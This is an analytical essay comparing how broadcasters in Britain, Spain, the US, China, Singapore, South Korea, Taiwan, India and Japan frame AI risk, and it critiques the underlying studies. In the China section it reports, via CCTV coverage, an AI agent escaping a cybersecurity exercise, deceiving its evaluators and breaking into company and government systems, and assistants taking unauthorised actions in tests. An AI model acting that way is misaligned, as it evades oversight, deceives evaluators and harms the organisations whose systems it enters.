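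The article describes coverage as mainly "citizen" in focus, but this label is a poor guide to how much the programmes covered privacy or any other right. The article's method defines focus as who is at the centre of the story, such as an official or a member of the public, while its results describe focus as the audience TVE intended the item for. Interviews with ordinary people were rare throughout.

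Company representatives and developers were coded as the main source in all 46 items on AI that TVE ran in 2021. By 2023 that figure had fallen to 25, while the figure for experts such as academics had risen to 38. Relying on industry for every story would be remarkable and would help explain optimistic coverage, but the coders may have used the category as a default. Two researchers coded the items independently, but the article gives no agreement statistic that would help settle this.

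### Other public broadcasters

Martín Martín and colleagues describe research on television news about AI as scarce, particularly for public channels. The Dutch study they cite, by Maurice Vergeer, used newspapers, as did the studies of Germany and Sweden by Zai and colleagues and by Bruinsma and colleagues. These studies are useful for comparing the press, but they don't show how ARD and ZDF in Germany, RAI in Italy, NOS in the Netherlands or the Nordic public broadcasters present AI in their bulletins.

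### Are European public media privacy-centred?

The broadcast evidence gives little support to the common claim that European public media treat AI mainly as a privacy problem while Americans worry about jobs or doom.

| Study | What it covers | Leading subjects | Privacy | Extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be Broadcast, as reported by Prolific North | British television and radio | Jobs, then scams and deepfakes | Named with bias as a concern in health stories | Linked to national broadcasters, with no percentage |
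| Lao and You | BBC website, 78 articles | Eight risks, not counted | No category | No category |
| Leotescu | BBC website, 60 articles | Research and development | Among the negative themes, not counted | Not among the main topics |
| Martín Martín and colleagues | TVE news, 426 items | Economy, science and technology, health | No category listed | No category listed |
| Bayet and colleagues | 16 French outlets | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

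In Britain and Spain, where studies have counted the subjects covered, the most common are economic or technical. Privacy may well have been more common than the table suggests, since none of the coders had a category for it. A TVE report on a fine for misusing personal data would presumably have been coded as legislation, security or the economy. Nobody has shown that privacy was the dominant subject, although these studies cannot show that it was rare.

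These researchers may also have missed some coverage of privacy because they all searched for AI by name or used a section devoted to it. A bulletin about a leaked medical database or police cameras might never use the term, but it would still teach viewers to see technology as a threat to their personal information. Graves-Sandriman's comparison of "big data" and "generative AI" articles showed that the choice of search term matters. A fair test would involve searching for data protection and surveillance as well as AI, then checking how often the stories overlap.

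The popular claim may be based more on European law than on European news. The EU has a well-known data-protection regulation, and an Italian regulator's action against ChatGPT made headlines abroad, including on the BBC's site in January 2024. But inferring from such laws that a country's news must match them assumes that framing predicts regulation.

### What impartiality rules can do

European broadcasters work under legal duties that newspapers do not have. In Britain, these duties apply to commercial stations such as LBC as well as the BBC. Ofcom's broadcasting code requires "due impartiality" in news and on matters of political controversy or current public policy. Under the code, "due" means appropriate to the subject, so broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time.

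One way the rules could affect AI coverage is by encouraging debates between a researcher who fears a catastrophe and another who thinks the fear is absurd. That is fair where experts disagree, as they do about extinction. But viewers may conclude that experts disagree about the whole subject, including points on which the guests would agree, such as the value of testing models. In a 2011 review of the BBC's science coverage, the geneticist Steve Jones criticised the broadcaster for a related problem, giving too much attention to marginal opinions on settled questions such as human-caused climate change. Producers covering AI have a harder task because less is settled.

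A newspaper can campaign for a licensing law in its editorials, but a BBC or LBC newsreader cannot. This also makes a remedy more likely to go unmentioned if no politician proposes it, as happened with negotiation over Kuwait in Entman's example.

Impartiality rules have much less effect on which stories editors choose or how dramatic they sound. A broadcaster can report on a deepfake scam without including an opposing view, for example. This may be why a broadcasting system with strict rules could still produce the coverage that Be Broadcast called 52 per cent alarmist. Researchers could test the effect of the rules by comparing British bulletins with British newspapers from the same days, using the same categories.

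Martín Martín and colleagues quote Spain's 2006 law on state broadcasting, which requires TVE to promote pluralism and participation and to help advance the information society ("impulsar la sociedad de la información"). A newsroom could take the last duty as a reason to explain new technology and encourage people to use it. The many items on health and science are consistent with this, although editors might have chosen them anyway.

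### Broadcasters with a stake in AI

Broadcasters report on AI while it changes their own business. AI assistants answer questions about the news, sometimes using the broadcasters' journalism, and people who get an answer there may never visit the original. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, most often with sourcing.

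Journalists are well placed to judge whether an answer misreports the news, and the test covered many languages. But the models have changed since 2025, so the figure applies to older products. The test's publishers also compete with the products they tested. When they reported the result in their bulletins, they were covering their own research on a rival and presenting AI to viewers as a threat to reliable information. This does not discredit the test, just as Be Broadcast's business does not discredit its count. But competing with AI products gives public broadcasters a reason to find misinformation more newsworthy than, for example, an AI system that evades its operator's controls.

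Broadcasters also use AI themselves. Martín Martín and colleagues note that RTVE, the corporation that runs TVE, has used AI to try to produce large volumes of news, and that its training institute helps to run a master's degree in journalism and AI. They cite research finding that cost and a shortage of specialists held back European public broadcasters that wanted to do more with AI. An organisation that is recruiting AI engineers and looking for ways to save money has some reason to view the technology favourably, but its reporters may also understand it better. Nobody has yet separated these influences, for instance by comparing coverage before and after a newsroom adopted AI tools.

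French public radio is more restrictive. Radio France's *Annexe à la Charte d'engagements et d'usages de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) bans staff from using AI to generate text, sound, graphics or video from scratch. It makes exceptions for internal experiments and, under human supervision, for content that teaches people about AI, including news about AI and work against disinformation. A reporter could play a cloned voice to show how a telephone scam works, but could not use one to read the traffic news. If staff follow the rule, listeners will hear openly synthetic voices on Radio France mostly in items that explain AI, and often in ones that warn about it.

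## How do American broadcasters present AI risk?

American broadcasters have no equivalent of Britain's duty of due impartiality. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, expected them to air opposing views on controversial issues until it abolished this policy, known as the fairness doctrine, in 1987. A channel can now campaign for or against AI regulation, and in September 2026 different channels gave very different accounts of the same warnings.

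### Networks, cable channels and public broadcasting

ABC, CBS and NBC are commercial networks that supply programmes to local stations. Their main national news programmes are a half-hour evening bulletin and a morning show. CNN, Fox News and MS NOW (MSNBC until November 2025) are cable channels that carry news and talk for most of the day. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi et al., 2026) analysed captions from 408,464 news programmes shown between January 2013 and March 2025. The cable channels averaged roughly 20 to 24 hours of news a day, and the networks' New York stations averaged 8 to 13, some of it presumably local. Cable channels can therefore return to the same argument about AI throughout an evening.

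Most of the partisan difference is on cable. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on 13.4 million segments from 2012 to 2022, which found that the three networks kept covering similar topics in similar language while cable news grew more divided. Business channels also differ. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), Fox Business covers Democrats more often and more negatively than Republicans, like Fox News, while CNBC and Bloomberg are more balanced and less political.

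The federal government has more direct power over the networks than over cable channels, because the local stations that carry the networks need FCC licences. In July 2026, *Broadcast networks wrestle with whether to air Trump's conspiracy theories* (Noveck, 2026) described the networks weighing that choice against the risk of sanctions for dropping the president. Cable channels need no licence, but their owners need approval for mergers. Paramount, which owns CBS, has agreed a deal for CNN's parent company, and the Pew Research Center has asked what this means for CNN.

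The public broadcasting sector is small. PBS supplies television programmes, including the daily *PBS News Hour*, to local public stations, and NPR does the same for radio. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to the stations. The corporation then closed. Stations now rely on donations, sponsors, foundations and, in some places, state governments. Small rural stations had depended most on the federal money.

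### ChatGPT in the captions, 2023 and 2024

*How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in Columbia Journalism Review by Columbia University's Tow Center, was one of the earliest counts of AI coverage on American television. It used GDELT's closed-caption data to track mentions of ChatGPT over the six months after its release in November 2022. Stations began running chatbot stories almost daily in early 2023. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered ChatGPT more than general news channels did, and CNN and Fox News covered it more than MSNBC.

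The business channels steadily ran stories about what OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were doing, so their viewers heard about ChatGPT mainly as a contest between companies. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told the Tow Center that coverage of the technology tended to follow the companies' claims about it.

CNN and Fox News both examined how chatbots would affect education and jobs. Fox also raised political bias, and one of its hosts called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon". The channel often mentioned Elon Musk, who had warned that ChatGPT could become "woke" and later urged a six-month pause in AI development.

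Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, described a cycle in which extreme hopes and fears give way to more sober reporting after a few months. The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) shows that the company had largely disappeared from the captions by April 2024. But the search covered only OpenAI's name, so stations may have moved on to other companies or to AI in general. For the same reason, the 2023 ranking is a poor guide to 2026, when much AI news is about electricity, jobs or other companies' models.

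### What AI has to compete with

The GDELT Project's early test of on-screen text search covers CNN, MS NOW and Fox News from January 2025 to 10 June 2026. None of the published searches was for AI, but they show how crowded the news was. These are some of the results, in hours during which the words were visible:

| Words on screen | CNN | MS NOW | Fox News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 3,064 | 3,116 | 2,183 |
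| Iran | 897 | 561 | 525 |
| Immigration or refugees | 206 | 140 | 121 |
| Inflation | 39.5 | 26.6 | 15.4 |
| White House ballroom | 20.5 | 20.6 | 6.4 |
| Antifa | 3.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

Trump's name was on screen for more than a fifth of all the hours in the period, including advertisements. The figures are preliminary, and they count words scrolling along the bottom of the screen even if the presenter is discussing something else. Still, the channels differed widely in the subjects they showed. Fox accounted for about 70 per cent of the antifa total and 13 per cent of the ballroom total, though it showed fewer hours than CNN on most of the other subjects. Channels that differ this much on domestic politics will probably also differ on AI once it becomes a party matter.

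### Fox News and the "red-techno scare"

*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines how Fox News has talked about AI risk since ChatGPT's release. It uses a version of discourse analysis designed for the study, closely reading how language presents a subject and makes some responses to it seem reasonable. This method is suited to studying how Fox builds an argument, but less suited to measuring how often the argument airs, which would be necessary for comparing Fox with other channels.

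Hansen found that Fox mainly described AI risk as a danger from China, as the result of "the Left" imposing its ideology, or as something individuals must handle themselves. The first account suggests that America should build AI faster, the second that officials and engineers should keep their politics out of the models, and the third that users should be careful and parents should watch their children. Someone who saw only these accounts would have little reason to ask for safety tests or licences.

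Hansen argues that the patterns together form a "red-techno scare", a contemporary kind of anti-communism that tries to "reconstruct capitalism". The paper is open about its normative aim, which is AI that improves society, and proposes a way of talking about risk that centres on human flourishing. The label is therefore partly a criticism of Fox, and the evidence for it needs to be separated from the evidence for the patterns.

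Other reporting supports the first two patterns. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* reports that Fox Business acknowledged local worries about water and bills but increasingly cast opponents of data centres as anti-growth, anti-AI or aligned with China. Berger's *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition* quotes the Fox Business host Stuart Varney calling the opposition "an attack on American success". Media Matters, which published both, is a progressive watchdog that looks for faults in conservative media, but the quotations are on the record. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found similar complaints about "woke" AI on right-leaning news websites.

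The China pattern extends beyond Fox. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" in the wider American debate, and mentions a group backed by technology figures that paid influencers to present China as a threat. In July the *New York Times* led its front page with a story about foreign actors exploiting the division over AI. The story relied heavily on a report by the firm Alethea, which counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media over six months, according to ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026). That is roughly four a day across the three countries, which seems far too few to explain protests all over the United States.

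"Scare" also implies that the threat is exaggerated, and some of it was. After the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed on Fox Business that China's government was fuelling the protests, Fox News apologised on air and admitted there was "no evidence". But China really is the main rival of the American AI industry, and this kind of reading would put a sober report on that rivalry under the same heading. The label fits individual responsibility least well. Advice on spotting a cloned voice is ordinary consumer journalism, and only a comparison with CNN or the networks could show that Fox offers it as a substitute for regulation. Broadcasts are also weak evidence of motives, including whether anyone at Fox is attempting to reconstruct capitalism. The evidence supports the claim that Fox often blames China and the left for AI risk, and "red-techno scare" is one interpretation of that habit.

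### Conservatives disagree about data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, have given television a local AI story about particular towns and their angry residents. But in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only a quarter of Americans had heard or read a lot about data centres, while half had heard a little and a quarter nothing. Those who had heard more viewed data centres more negatively, though people who already disliked them may have followed the story more closely.

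Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* collects remarks from April to mid-June 2026 by a dozen conservative or right-wing figures who criticised AI or data centres and nine who defended them. The critics used different frames. Megyn Kelly worried about an "existential threat" and about children's future livelihoods. Tucker Carlson and Matt Walsh objected to surveillance, which would count as privacy-centred framing on a European public channel. A guest on Steve Bannon's programme talked about energy costs, water and land values. Among the defenders, Ben Shapiro expected AI to lower prices, and a guest host on Mark Levin's radio show said that reports of layoffs left out the construction jobs.

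Glenn Beck is harder to classify with a single label, because he evidently fears advanced AI but also wants America to build the infrastructure for it. He told opponents of data centres that the alternative was their grandchildren living under an all-powerful Chinese AI. He has also signed at least one open letter calling for limits on AI development.

Media Matters picked the examples to illustrate a split among conservatives, so its list shows that they disagree but not how many are on each side. Most of the remarks come from podcasts, online shows and talk radio. Only two of the 21 people were speaking on Fox News, and they differed about jobs. Mollie Hemingway sympathised with graduates who had booed speakers for praising AI, while Greg Gutfeld expected AI to create as many jobs as it destroyed. So Fox News, the channel Hansen studied, does air some disagreement, at least about employment.

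Children come up in these remarks mostly as future workers or as heirs to a world dominated by China. The exception was Alex Jones, who claimed that young people who use AI were losing IQ points and becoming depressed. Harm to young users should be counted separately because it suggests product rules and age limits, which the jobs and China frames would not. No published count of American television news separates stories about this harm from other AI stories, so their share of airtime in 2026 is unknown.

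### Loss of control reaches the evening news

In mid-September 2026, warnings from AI researchers became the top story on network television. Bonilla (2026) reviewed the 14 September bulletins in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*. He accused ABC and NBC of "echoing hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse" but thought CBS had let viewers decide for themselves. Four days later, in the Fox News column *BROADCAST BIAS*, Graham (2026) compared the networks' coverage to panic about global warming and named David Muir of ABC and Savannah Guthrie and Tom Llamas of NBC among those leading it. By then, President Trump had called the fear of extinction a "hoax".

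Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center, whose stated aim is to combat falsehoods in the news media. Graham is a longtime writer for the same organisation, so the two are hardly independent sources. "Hysterical" is their judgement, but three networks did treat the danger of AI as the main news of the day, which was unusual for a subject that had been competing with a war in Iran and rising inflation.

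Fox appears to have handled the same news very differently. The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), which is openly hostile to Fox, summarises 20 hours of the channel's output from the week ending 20 September in *Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!*. It describes hosts defending the AI industry against experts who were asking for more regulation. Twenty hours is at most a seventh of what a cable news channel airs in a week, and an unfriendly viewer may notice the worst of it. But conservative critics of the networks and this critic of Fox both describe ABC and NBC giving the warnings great prominence and Fox hosts playing them down.

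The division was not complete. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained about the publicity for a researcher who had left Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, after a short time and made dire predictions, and it noted that Fox had interviewed him too. PBS also reported on an Anthropic researcher's resignation as a warning about AI, and ran a separate item on AI "going rogue". Nobody has published a count of PBS's AI coverage, so it is unclear how much time public television gave the risk.

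By the end of the month the networks had turned to remedies. After a White House summit on AI, Houck (2026) attacked ABC and CBS in *We Are DOOMED*, also for NewsBusters, for criticising the lack of new regulation. Bonilla had praised CBS just two weeks earlier, so one night's bulletin is a poor basis for characterising a network.

ABC and NBC featured a danger that the president dismissed, although under Entman's cascade model we would expect network news to take its frame from the White House. They could do so within their usual standards because the researchers and companies building AI systems were warning about them, which gave reporters authoritative people to quote in opposition to the president.

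### One American framing or several?

Fear may well be common to most American news about AI, but the channels disagree about what to be afraid of. In September 2026 ABC's evening bulletin presented the technology as the danger, while Fox hosts had spent much of the summer presenting the danger as the people who wanted to stop it. Some research treats American coverage as uniform. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) ascribes a "cautionary bias" to North American news narratives as a whole, and Choi and Babcock argue in *American Paranoia* that fear runs through articles from both Fox News and the *New York Times*. Their evidence came partly from pasting written articles into ChatGPT and asking it what the author was afraid of. That question presupposes fear, so finding it in both outlets is weak evidence for their claim.

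American broadcasters frame AI risk in several ways, so a single national score depends heavily on how researchers combine them. Suppose a network bulletin has two minutes on AI each night, 80 per cent of it fear-centred, and a cable channel has 20 minutes, 20 per cent of it fear-centred. Averaging the two channels' percentages gives 50 per cent, while pooling all 22 minutes gives 25 per cent. If the bulletin has seven million viewers and the cable channel two million, weighting the minutes by viewers gives 36 per cent. A country that scored 40 per cent would look less fearful than the United States by the first method and more fearful by the other two.

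Scoring each channel separately and reporting its audience size would avoid this. It would also better reflect the political divide, since senators drafting limits on AI and a president who calls the danger a hoax can each find a national channel that takes their side. But even those scores would put very different threats in one category. A segment warning that China will win the AI race is fear-centred by any reasonable coding, yet it recommends building faster with fewer rules.

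## How do Asian broadcasters present AI risk?

Carma, a commercial media-monitoring firm, compared AI coverage in 37 markets during 2025. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that, in this comparison, Asian media tended to present AI as transformative, while European media described more gradual and conditional change. China and India were among the most pro-AI markets. Across all 37 markets, chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators, so part of the optimism may come from whom reporters quote.

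Carma's figures cover all news media and stop in December 2025, before the AI accidents of summer 2026. They also group together broadcasters as different as China's party-run channels, Japan's fee-funded NHK and India's hundreds of commercial news channels.

### China: what the Party permits

China Media Group runs CCTV, the international channel CGTN and China National Radio, and answers to the Communist Party's propaganda department. In 2016 Xi Jinping told state media that their surname must be "Party". China Media Project (2026), a research group that monitors Chinese journalism, says the Party demands that journalists emphasise positives and suppress critical coverage. A CCTV editor therefore has little room to blame a Chinese ministry for an AI accident.

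In autumn 2026, state outlets published some frightening stories about AI. Party control was more evident in how they described the source of the danger and who was dealing with it than in whether they reported it.

The fullest example is *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* ("How can countries hold the line together when AI oversteps?", 2026), a long report from CCTV's news app, 央视新闻. It describes how an OpenAI agent, without human orders, broke out of a cybersecurity exercise in July, deceived its evaluators and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health-insurance site in June, and the company did not notify Australia until September. Liu Dian of Fudan University warned that such an agent could in theory attack a city's traffic lights. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University repeated the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison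 of AI to a lovable young animal that may grow into a tiger.

Most coders would call this coverage fear-centred. It covers agentic risk and, by discussing loss of control, catastrophic risk. But the accidents happened in the United States, and the AI researcher Zeng Yi blamed the companies and US regulators. The coverage presents China as updating its safety framework and calling for international cooperation. Zeng also said that the agent had not meant to harm anyone. *AI失控不代表其产生自主意识* (2026), an item from CCTV's website reposted by the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, makes the similar point that loss of control does not show that AI has become conscious.

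A report two weeks later assigned the danger in the same way. *从失控入侵到擅自行动，人工智能为何频频“闯祸”？* (王, 张 and 唐, 2026), published on CCTV's app, asks why AI keeps causing trouble. Its runaway agents are all foreign, including two assistants that took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 British tests. It gives one sentence to the dangers inside China, which are face-swapping fraud and AI-generated rumours. It blames the accidents on the technology's autonomy, an industry that spends too little on safety, and careless users, then lists Chinese regulations, which it calls a "safety belt" for innovation. Someone who read only this would learn of a serious danger but have little reason to ask the government for anything it was not already doing.

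State media air some criticism of existing rules. In the same report, Cheng Ying, of a government research institute, argues that registering AI services in advance and isolating them in test environments no longer suit highly autonomous agents. In the September report, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recommends that governments have outside evaluators check high-risk systems. CCTV may air such proposals because officials are already considering them. Even so, its viewers hear about remedies for loss of control, which are mostly absent from Hansen's account of Fox News.

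### China: the limit at slowing down

The Chinese government dismissed some of September's American extinction warnings as "fearmongering". Thorbecke (2026) explains in a Bloomberg column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, that Beijing saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. In an earlier Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), she argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart. This fits the CCTV app's presentation of fraud and rumours as the domestic dangers.

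China National Radio's website published an article on whether AI development should slow down, *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡, 2026). It reports a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI might kill everyone within ten years, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down together. For the opposing view, it cites Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called the choice between safety and speed a false one, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared talk of extinction to science fiction. It concludes that both ignoring safety and paying too much attention to it are unwise. Everyone it cites works outside China, so slowing down comes across as a foreign debate. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down either, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*.

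These few examples are mostly text from apps and websites, so they cannot show how often CCTV's bulletins mention loss of control. Two programmes from the same summer suggest that the subject also appeared on television. In August the financial broadcaster Yicai (第一财经) advertised a talk show with the question of what people should do if AI evolved beyond their understanding or ability to intervene (*【今晚播出】AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？*, 2026). In July a CCTV current-affairs programme covered Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, and CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) presents "immense opportunities" and "governance challenges" together, with China's proposals as the answer to both.

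### China: shared copy and foreign audiences

Chinese outlets often publish the same text. *比AI乱说话更可怕的风险* (2026), from Hebei's provincial broadcaster 河北广播电视台, opens with the same words as CCTV's October report. The article on China National Radio's site came from the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), and People's Daily Online ran the newspaper's *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) the same day. Provincial television channels have also long relayed CCTV's main evening news.

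If researchers sampled 20 Chinese outlets and found the same report on losing control of AI in 15 of them, they could fairly conclude that the report reached a large audience, but not that 15 newsrooms had independently judged the risk important. They might be able to draw that second conclusion if 15 American stations had each written their own report.

The examples from CGTN, which broadcasts to foreigners, are more hopeful. In July 2025, CGTN's *Different AI action plans* (2025) discussed the narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI, and its guests favoured cooperation and open-source technology. In June 2026, CGTN (2026) published a survey whose respondents said AI was driving a new round of productivity growth in the media. CGTN recruited them from "global netizens", but people who answer a CGTN poll probably do not represent the world's internet users.

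CGTN also uses AI to make its own programmes, including *Fractured America*, a video series about class divides and labour disputes in the United States (Osman, *Guerrilla influencers and AI news anchors*). Radio France would not let its staff make such a series. Another Chinese state animation portrays the United States as a white eagle in a martial-arts fable about the war in Iran (The Star, *China's state media turns to social media and AI*, 2026). Foreign viewers of these channels might therefore have encountered AI mainly as a Chinese achievement and a tool for mocking America, while users of CCTV's domestic app were reading about rogue agents.

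This material is not enough to compare how often Chinese television frames AI in terms of fear and in terms of opportunity. *生成式人工智能政府新闻的批判性话语分析* (王 and 刘, 2025) studies a related kind of text, government news about generative AI. A broadcast study would be feasible, since The GDELT Project's *Visual Explorer* (2023) transcribed and translated sample broadcasts from two CCTV channels.

### Singapore: 44 online stories

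CNA, formerly Channel NewsAsia, belongs to Mediacorp, Singapore's public broadcaster, and broadcasts across Asia. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared CNA's website with those of CNN and Al Jazeera English, which the Qatari government funds. The study found 44 stories about AI in journalism on the three sites from March 2022 to March 2024. It assigned each story one tone and one of the frames that the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet devised for science news.

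| | Al Jazeera English | CNA | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic development and competitiveness | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Morality and ethics | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Runaway science | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Public accountability and governance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Social progress | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle way | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Scientific uncertainty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **All stories** | **10** | **15** | **19** |
| Positive tone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
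| Neutral tone | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Negative tone | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Al Jazeera and CNA used the economic frame most often, while CNN used the ethics frame most. Al-Zoubi and colleagues describe Al Jazeera and CNA as mostly neutral in tone and CNN as mostly negative. They suggest that Qatar and Singapore have an interest in AI success stories because both want to diversify their economies and compete in AI. This explanation is plausible, but they did not interview editors or test it against any other country.

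With so few stories, one editor's decision can change the result. Neutral was the most common tone at both Al Jazeera and CNA, but by only one story at each. The economic frame appeared in 5 of 15 stories at CNA and 2 of 19 at CNN. If the two broadcasters had the same underlying habits, a difference this large would still turn up about one time in five, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts that the study did not run. The study also reports no agreement statistic, and its tone counts for CNN add up to 18 stories instead of 19.

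Some coding choices were also difficult. CNA's story about the publisher Axel Springer closing a news service, with the loss of 80 jobs, was coded as ethics but could as easily have been coded as economic. The researchers dropped Nisbet's conflict frame because no story fitted it, yet one CNN headline described media companies waging "a cold war on AI". CNN was one of those companies, which had blocked ChatGPT from accessing their content, so some of its negative tone may reflect its own dispute with AI developers.

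The study's narrow subject is a bigger limitation than its size. A search for AI and journalism finds stories about newsroom layoffs and faulty articles, but it misses most stories about data protection, rogue agents or extinction. "Runaway science" accounts for 4 of the 44 stories, which is almost no evidence of how much attention these broadcasters give to catastrophic risk. The counts are evidence of how three broadcasters' websites covered AI's arrival in their own industry.

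*Exploring AI identity* (Tandoc, Seet and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on Singapore. It reports a hand-coded analysis of 336 articles from three major Singaporean news websites about communicative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that exchange messages with people. The articles tended to focus on benefits and advances, and to present the technology as a tool instead of something like a person. Risks, regulation, responsibility and conflict became more prominent after ChatGPT's release. The description of Singaporean news as opportunity-centred therefore fits websites, though less well after 2022. Nobody seems to have checked whether CNA's television bulletins changed in the same way.

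### South Korea: business news and worried readers

South Korea has two large broadcasters with public obligations, KBS and MBC, and a big commercial one, SBS. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) groups broadcasters with newspapers, magazines and news agencies. It covers 56,468 articles from 115 outlets on Naver, the country's leading web portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. These articles are online text, but many Koreans get their news this way. Kim and Jung cite a survey in which 69 per cent of Koreans reached news through search engines and aggregators, compared with an average of 33 per cent across 46 countries.

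A topic model grouped the nearly 1.8 million sentences in the articles. The largest topic was how companies were adopting generative AI, followed by AI and robots, new business models, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, changes in the stock market, and stock investment. This resembles the American business channels' treatment of ChatGPT as a contest between companies. But these six topics together contain only about 12 per cent of the sentences.

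Business coverage is also not always optimistic. A report on falling profits at Samsung, for example, is economic news but not opportunity-centred. The topic model did not record whether articles were favourable, so the evidence supports describing the coverage as "business-centred" more firmly than "opportunity-centred".

Readers' comments had a different emphasis. Kim and Jung collected the ten most-liked comments on each article, 68,393 in all, and removed very short ones. The largest topic was short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall, followed by smartphones and Korean internet companies. Other topics included game regulation and cryptocurrency losses. One comment imagined machines overpowering people and keeping them as servants, but the model put it under cryptocurrency, so the topic labels don't show that anyone mentioned loss of control.

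Kim and Jung measured risk by scoring how similar each topic was in meaning to descriptions of 22 known risks, with a maximum score of 1. For news, cybersecurity scored highest, at 0.576, followed by misuse at 0.558. For comments, misuse scored highest, at 0.507, just ahead of disruption to industries, and the labour market came fourth. Privacy was not in the top five for either, although it ranked third in the government's guidelines on generative AI.

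The scores measure resemblance rather than alarm, so an article advertising security software could score highly on cybersecurity without worrying anyone. Extinction is not among the 22 risks, and the closest to loss of control, "governance", also covers technical matters such as whether systems work together. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of how far coverage amplified risk. Despite its title, the study does not measure a shift from innovation to risk over time.

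Korean broadcasters often post reports from their news bulletins on Naver, along with the scripts. Researchers could therefore separate KBS, MBC and SBS from the other outlets in a dataset like this one and approximate a study of broadcasts without transcribing recordings.

### Taiwan: national pride

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so the AI boom is a national success story there. *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage* (Kung, 2026), a master's thesis, compared the subjects, emotional language, sources and frames in 988 articles about generative AI, sampled at regular intervals from four news websites (*ETtoday*, *Liberty Times*, *United Daily News* and *Economic Daily News*). The coverage combined optimism about technology with national feeling, and often linked AI to Taiwan's competitiveness, industrial strengths and development.

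This framing centres on opportunity, but for the nation more than for the user. Unlike a cheerful story about a chatbot saving office workers an hour a day, a cheerful story about Taiwanese factories supplying the world's AI servers would make a restriction on AI development look like a blow to the country. Such coverage could discourage ministers from supporting an international slowdown, even if readers worried about AI at home.

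Kung's scheme has categories for both benefits and risks, and national concerns also affect some of the risks. One *Liberty Times* story cited in the thesis reported that the armed forces had banned personnel from uploading official or personal information to generative AI, for fear of leaks. That could count as privacy-centred or as a matter of national security. Another reported that Taiwan's security agency had accused China of using AI to intensify its "cognitive warfare". This story presents the rivalry with China as a threat to Taiwanese voters and readers, whereas Fox mostly uses it as an argument for building AI faster.

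The thesis covers websites, including a business newspaper's, where economic stories are routine. It doesn't show whether Taiwanese television coverage of AI is as patriotic.

### India: a pro-AI market with little evidence from television

India has a public broadcaster, Doordarshan, and many commercial channels in many languages. Carma ranks India among the most pro-AI countries, which is consistent with the claim that coverage centres on opportunity, but the ranking does not show what Doordarshan or a Hindi news channel broadcasts. A six-country comparison of AI risks in the news includes India, but only articles in English. An English-language business site and a Hindi evening debate programme could easily present AI in opposite ways.

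Global Voices' *Artificial Intelligence Narratives* (2024), a qualitative report from an international network of writers, argues that stories about AI vary with cultural values and that even the term "artificial intelligence" carries a narrative. This is a good reason to study Indian languages separately. A search for the English abbreviation "AI" in Hindi captions would miss reports that used a Hindi term.

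In India, the commercial channel Aaj Tak introduced an AI newsreader called Sana in 2023, and Doordarshan introduced two in 2024 on its channel for farmers. Like the European broadcasters that use AI, they may have some reason to present it favourably, but finding out whether they do would require counting how often their bulletins do so.

### Japan: the missing bulletins

Japan would be a useful test because its public broadcaster, NHK, is large and legally distant from government. Most of NHK's income comes from household fees. The Broadcasting Act requires both NHK and commercial channels to be politically fair and to present disputed questions from as many angles as possible. These duties resemble Britain's, so comparing NHK with the BBC could help separate the effect of impartiality rules from that of national culture.

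Researchers do not appear to have published an English-language count of AI items on NHK's news comparable with the Spanish study of TVE, so no broadcast count supports the claim that Japanese television focuses on AI's opportunities. NHK has covered both the opportunities and the risks. In 2016 it broadcast a documentary in which the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu explored AI, under a title that presented the technology as a possible angel or devil. Coding that programme under a single frame would miss one of the two sides.

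## Which differences between countries appear when all are measured the same way?

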